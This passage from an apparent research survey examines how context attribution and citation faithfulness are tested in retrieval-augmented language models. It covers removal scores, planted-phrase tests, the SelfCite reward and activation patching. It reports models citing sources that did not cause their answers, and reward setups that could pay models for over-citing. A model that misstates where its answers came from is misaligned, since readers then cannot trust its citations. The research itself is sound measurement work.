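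The removal operator also matters. Basu and Chakraborty found that replacing words instead of deleting them can reverse the verdict on attention scores. When they repeated the test in six languages with seven models, the results still depended on the operator, for gradient scores as well as attention. Which score did better also varied, so testing one model in one language is not enough to rank the two. With LFM2 on French text, gradients beat 73.4% of random word sets and attention beat 59.6%, while with Qwen on German text, attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7% against 80.4%.

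### Why removal is still a reasonable standard

The main defence of using removal is that it tests a method's scores against the model's behaviour. If a method scores sentence 2 highest, anyone with access to the model can delete the sentence and see whether the answer becomes less probable. If it doesn't, the method was wrong about that prompt. Agreement with annotators can't test this, because annotators mark what supports the answer without seeing what the model did with it.

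This also weakens the objection that scoring methods against removal is circular. If we want to know the effect of removal, judging a method by how well it predicts that effect is no more circular than checking a weather forecast against the weather. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* takes this view, treating leave-one-out values as the correct answer and studying how few runs are needed to approximate them. But the predictions need to be for cases the method hasn't seen. ContextCite passes this test on new removals from the same context. AT2's test is harder because it predicts the effects of removals on new responses. Average attention uses no removals, so its good results on Llama can't come from having been fitted to them.

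The defence covers only claims about removal. A high LDS shows that the scores predict how the model behaves when text is removed. Claiming that they also show which text the model used in the intact prompt requires other evidence.

### Tests with a known answer

Testers can check attention, gradient and similarity scores on prompts where they know the cause of the response in advance. They insert text that steers the model to an unusual output, keep only the cases where that output appears, and check whether the method ranks the inserted text first. The output shows that the inserted text had an effect, so identifying the cause doesn't depend on the probability that a removal metric uses.

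Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. That is roughly the average over all their documents, and the rates on the two small sets were lower, at 90% and 85%. Counting the three highest-ranked sentences raised the first rate to 100% but left the second at 85%, so when ContextCite missed on the second set, it ranked the planted text fourth or lower.

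Tests with planted text can also reveal weaknesses in removal methods that removal metrics miss. In Wang and colleagues' test with five copies of an instruction, leave-one-out scoring missed most of the copies, yet it would still have had the largest possible top-1 drop. *The Why Behind the Action* also judged methods against correct answers that didn't come from a removal metric. Scoring sentences in AI agents' records by the sum of drop and hold ranked a correct one first in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for leave-one-out.

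A third check is whether the scores are useful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* kept only the highest-scoring passages of Hotpot QA contexts and had the model answer 4,000 questions again. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a separate surrogate fitted to 32 removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 only ContextCite's top sources and asked whether its own earlier answer was correct. The model judged this substantially better than with the whole context. Both results show that the high-scoring text is relevant, but they can't show that it caused the original answer. A passage that misled the model deserves a high contributive score, yet keeping it would make the new answer worse.

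Planted text has drawbacks too. The tester chooses it to dominate the response, so it is much easier to find than a sentence that shifts an answer from 0.60 to 0.80. The assumption that the planted text caused the response can also be wrong. The test counted the Tupper Lake article as a miss for ContextCite, although the model refused to summarise it even without the planted text. And a good result on planted text doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, where several passages may each contribute a little and no one knows the right ranking.

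## Testing the citations a model writes

Many retrieval systems have the model add citations as it writes, as in "The bridge opened in 1931 [2]". A reader is likely to take the marker to mean that passage 2 gives the date and that the model got the date from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement.

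| | The passage caused the statement | The passage did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the statement | Faithful citation | Correct but post-rationalised citation |
| The passage doesn't support it | Misread source | Wrong citation |

Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that already knows the answer may cite the first document because it agrees, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader who opens the documents can see that the second citation is wrong, but can't tell the first from a citation by a model that got its answer there.

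A model can also cite the passage that caused its error, as when it misreads passage 3 of the Harnfield example and writes "The bridge opened in 1928 [3]". Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, the citation still isn't faithful, because the passage doesn't support the statement.

### Why entailment checks miss the difference

Researchers usually evaluate citations with an entailment check, in which a separate model judges whether the cited passage implies the statement. Even a perfect checker could not detect post-rationalisation, because it receives only the passage and the statement. Suppose two models both write "The bridge opened in 1931 [2]", but only one learned the date in training. The checker's inputs are identical, so it must give both citations the same score. Removing passage 2, however, lowers the log-probability of the date by 0.05 for the model that learned it and by 2.94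 for the other. Consistent with this limitation of entailment checks, Abbas and colleagues found that an entailment checker could not pick out answers from memory.

Entailment checks aren't always reliable tests of correctness either. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether the evidence supports a generated sentence. One entailment model had an AUROC of 0.90 on short factual claims but 0.53, close to chance, on long-form answers. Doubling the amount of text it could read didn't help. BERTScore, which measures only how similar the words are, reached 0.91 on the same long answers. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims, scored 0.88 on the short claims and 0.85 on the long answers, but none of the eight scorers got above 0.62 on a set of questions written by experts. A published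 rate of correct citations therefore depends partly on the choice of checker, and Ding and colleagues recommend validating a scorer on the kind of data it will be used for.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Testing whether a citation is faithful requires changing the prompt or looking inside the model. Wallat and colleagues change the prompt. They reason that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change what a faithful model cites, provided the answer stays the same. Their test has four steps:

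1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages in the prompt, and keep the answer with its citations.
2. Take a short phrase that has a citation, typically about four tokens, and append it to a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

In one test, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, after an unfinished sentence about America's problems. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

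The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for it | Share of reappearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for a different question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
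| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", a widely repeated figure. It is the highest of three rates and comes from one commercial model, Command R+, on one dataset. It is the share of doctored passages that the model cited, leaving out cases where the phrase didn't reappear, and not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. With every case counted, the three rates are 9%, 39% and 35%.

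Command R+ could also cite several passages for the same phrase, and its answers averaged about five citations in 2.4 sentences. In the *Rocky* example, the extra citation appeared alongside the good ones. A model that cites this freely may add a doubtful source without ignoring the right one.

The large difference between the rates shows that a passage's relevance also mattered. If the model had chosen citations only by matching words, it would have cited the random passages about as often as the relevant ones.

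The test assumes that the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in an earlier version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and say that verifying it would require examining the model's internal states.

### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to another passage. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman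 cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

Their main addition is a control without the planted words. The original test counted how often the model cited the altered passage, but the model might have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without the words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

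How much the control matters depends on which passage receives the words:

- If the passage was in the original prompt and the model hadn't cited it, the control rate is zero by construction. Taking the four words out restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer.
- If the passage is a new one from a different question, the control has to be measured, because swapping in the passage is itself a change. The models cited it without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.
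- If the model had already cited the passage for a different sentence, the result depends on what the tester counts. The base model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, which looks like severe post-rationalisation. But it had cited that passage in every control case, so the planted words actually lowered the rate. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the words, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

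Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations on the original phrase, so the problem with counting citations anywhere in the answer doesn't explain their 55%.

The table shows the attributable rates for passages that were in the prompt but not cited. The first column of results is for the base model. The other three are for search agents, which are models trained to issue searches and reason over the results. All three agents started from that base model.

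| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's rate on Natural Questions is a quarter of the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. The control is zero here, so it can't explain the difference. More likely causes are the different model, the limit of one citation per sentence, and counting every case instead of only those where the phrase reappeared. With that limit, a model can cite the altered passage only by dropping the right one, which is a more serious failure than adding a third source.

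Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the pooled rate for all three is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The low rate on RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers, is another reason not to treat a single rate as a property of a model. Neither experiment included a current frontier model.

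### Search agents and their base model

The three agents were trained with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding final answers that match a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether learning to answer correctly also improves citations and found no sign that it does. Only one of the twelve comparisons between an agent and its base model was statistically significant, and the agent did worse. In that comparison, R-Search's rate on RAGTruth was 3.0 points higher than its base model's, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.8.

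A plausible explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on the citations. An agent that finds the right answer but attaches the wrong citation still receives the full reward.

The result doesn't rule out a modest improvement, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. An improvement that large would halve the base rate on Natural Questions and is impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate is only 2.9%.

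The agents normally run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer in one turn. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions. The experiment also included no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

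Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the training reward, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. This would need no human labels or judge model. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore stray phrases there without becoming more faithful in general.

The flagged citations also have a more charitable reading, which the researchers acknowledge but haven't tested by hand. Once the words are in the altered passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. The cartoon summary mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so citing it is a poor choice but not absurd.

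More fundamentally, planting tests how a model chooses the marker, not where the statement came from. A model that takes the date from passage 2 and then chooses the marker by matching words would fail the test, although its answer came from the context. The test would also pass a model that answers from memory and then finds a passage to cite that supports the answer.

### Comparing the cited passage with the influential one

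Deleting passages tests the causal part of the claim more directly. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, uses a protocol that deletes each source in turn and compares the source that the model cited with the one whose deletion changed the answer most. The influence of source $s_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it:

$$\Delta_i = \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, Q) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)\big)$$

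The divergence is summed over the positions of the answer, leaving out the citation markers. If the model cited source $b$, the *causal citation gap* is

$$\text{gap} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

The gap is zero if the cited source was the most influential and positive if another source had more influence. Guo also gives a version for a known target answer. This version is a leave-one-out score, but the printed formula has the opposite sign from the one the text describes.

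Suppose a model answers "1931" to the Harnfield question and cites passage 3, which gives only the funding date. The table gives illustrative results, in nats, for a model that never learned the opening date and one that did, assuming that one other token has the remaining probability.

| Passage deleted | Never learned the date: probability of "1931" | $\Delta_i$ | Learned the date: probability of "1931" | $\Delta_i$ |
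|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | | 0.95 | |
| 1 (ferry) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 (opening) | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| 3 (funding) | 0.93 | 0.003 | 0.94 | 0.001 |

The gap is 2.65 for the first model, which clearly shows that the model cited the wrong source. The second model's gap is only 0.016, although its citation is just as wrong. If the second model had cited passage 2, the gap would be exactly zero, whether it had read the date there or remembered it.

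A tester should report the largest influence along with the gap, because a small gap doesn't show whether the citation is faithful if no deletion has much effect. Copies of a fact cause the same problem, because the gap is close to zero even if the model wrongly cites the ferry passage. Deleting all the copies together would expose the error.

### Training a model to cite what it needs

SelfCite, the method of Chuang and colleagues, uses removal to improve citations as well as to check them. It uses the sum of the drop and hold scores defined earlier, which simplifies to

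$$\text{reward}(E) = \log p(R \mid E, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E, Q)$$

Here $R$ is one statement of the answer and $E$ is the set of sentences it cites. The reward is high if the statement is probable with only the cited sentences and improbable without them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Have a model write an answer in which each statement ends with the numbers of the sentences it cites.
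2. For each statement, sample ten possible citations. After removing duplicates, about five remain on average.
3. Calculate the reward for each candidate, which takes two passes through the model.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest reward and leave the statement unchanged.
5. Pair each original answer with its improved version and label the improved one as preferred.
6. Train the model on 2,000 such pairs to make the preferred answers more probable than the others.

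The first four steps can improve citations without training. The last two train the model to write better citations directly, so it no longer needs to generate and score candidates.

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 already trained to write citations. They tested it on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether each cited sentence was relevant, and the researchers combined these judgments into an F1 score.

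| Method | Citation F1 | Average tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 removals | 64.3 | 93 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten | 77.5 | 93 |
| After training on the pairs | 77.9 | 106 |
| After training, best of ten | 79.1 | 95 |

ContextCite scored lower partly because it must find the important sentences from scratch, while SelfCite only ranks candidates from a model that already cites well. On Hotpot QA, choosing by drop alone raised LongCite-8B's F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, hold alone raised it to 67.0, and using both raised it to 68.8, so the two scores contribute different information. Training had almost no effect on how often the answers were correct.

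The reward doesn't penalize length, so a model can score well by citing too much. Adding a useful sentence to $E$ tends to raise the first term and lower the second. Citing the entire context would get the full difference between having the context and having none. The researchers limit this by excluding most citations longer than 384 tokens. During training they also pad the rejected answers with random nearby sentences, so that the preferred ones aren't consistently longer. Without padding, F1 on Hotpot QA fell to 60.5, below the untrained model's score, and the average citation grew to 153 tokens. Training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 also made the citations longer and worse.

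The same property encourages the model to cite every copy of a fact. Suppose two passages give the date, and either one alone gives the answer a probability of 0.9. Citing only one earns nothing, because the other still supports the answer when the cited passage is removed. Citing both earns 2.20 if the answer's probability with neither passage is 0.1. This may help a reader who wants all the evidence, but it doesn't show which copy the model used.

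### What the reward pays for when the model knows the fact

When a model can answer from memory, the drop in log-probability is small, which weakens the reward. The table shows the rewards for three possible citations of "1931", using the same two models as before. With no useful passage, the first model gives the date a probability of 0.05 and the second model gives it 0.90.

| Citation | Never learned the date | Learned the date |
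|---|---|---|
| Passage 2 (opening) | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| Passage 1 (ferry) | −2.94 | −0.05 |
| None | −2.94 | −0.05 |

The right citation still gets the highest reward for the model that learned the date, but the difference between the best and worst options shrinks from 5.89 to 0.11. Small effects on wording can then change which citation gets the highest reward. If an irrelevant passage made the phrasing of the statement 15% more probable, it would gain 0.14 and lose 0.05 on the date, for a reward of 0.09, which is higher than the reward for the passage that supports the date. Training on this choice would teach the model to cite passages with similar wording, which is the habit that the planting test detects.

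The procedure does not give less weight to pairs with a narrow margin. In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, from a summary of a government report, a citation of the three correct sentences scored 0.578, while another that missed one of them and included an irrelevant one scored 0.547. The correct citation scored higher, but only by 0.031. The candidates come from a model that already tends to cite supporting text, which provides some protection, because even a nearly random choice between them would often be a correct citation.

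Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should either say so or leave out the citation. SelfCite's reward can't teach a model to do this, because the reward for citing nothing is the log-probability of the statement without the context minus its log-probability with it, which is negative whenever the context helps at all. A citation that supports the statement will generally score higher, however little the model needed it. Such a citation is useful to a reader who wants to check the date, but misleading to one who wants to know where the model got it.

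Chuang and colleagues' results show that training made the citations more correct, but not whether it made them more faithful. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, and the score rose from 73.8 to 79.1. The gain shows that removal scores are useful for choosing supporting sentences, even when the training uses no human labels. To test faithfulness, one could compare the model before and after training, either on the planting test or by measuring how much removing the cited sentences changes its answers.

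### Tracing the decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that no test of inputs and outputs is enough, because a model can write the same text whether it used a document or not. They examined how Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters decides whether to add a citation. The prompt contained one document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a question about that fact. In a second version, the document stated a similar fact about something else. The model was instructed to cite the document only if it had used it.

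They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The measure was the difference between the model's raw scores for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, and for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

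"Clean" is the difference in the run with the relevant document, and "corrupted" is the difference in the run with the other document. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means it had no effect.

The decision whether to cite involved many components. An early layer processed the word "Uganda" in the document, and information from there reached the same word in the question. Patching the model's state at that word in the question could restore or suppress the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Attention heads in the middle layers then contributed, and disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching the name in the document with the name in the question, and that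 citing may happen in parallel with answering instead of as a result of it.

Their interventions support the idea that the two are partly separate. Strengthening the components that favoured citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening the components that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On Hotpot QA, where the model had to cite exactly the right set of documents, strengthening them raised its success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

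The evidence for shallow matching is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The two documents differed in both the name and the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the model matched the name or recognised that the document answers the question. Checking whether a document is about Uganda is also a sensible part of judging its relevance. And the summary of the mechanism describes a correct answer token as necessary for the citation, which doesn't fit well with two independent processes.

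A defender of removal tests can reply that whether a passage caused a statement depends on what the model would have done without it. Removing the passage tests that directly, on any model that gives access to its probabilities. Activation patching also relies on changes in the output, but it alters an internal state instead of the prompt. Van Dort and Heuss's hypothesis suggests a simple behavioural test, which is to give the model a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital and see whether the model cites the document. Without looking inside the model, Khan and Bhuyan found that a few matching words could attract a citation.

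Measurements of a model's internals don't necessarily measure faithfulness either. Dassen and colleagues labeled citations only by whether the source supported the claim, so even a perfect detector trained on those labels would accept a correct citation that the model added after answering from memory.

The reply is weakest when the model can also answer without the passage, because removing the passage then changes little whichever source the model used. Evidence from the model's internals might settle such cases, but it would have to show how the model produced both the answer and the citation. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, and they leave comparing the two mechanisms to future work. Their results also come from one small model and mostly from prompts with a single document.
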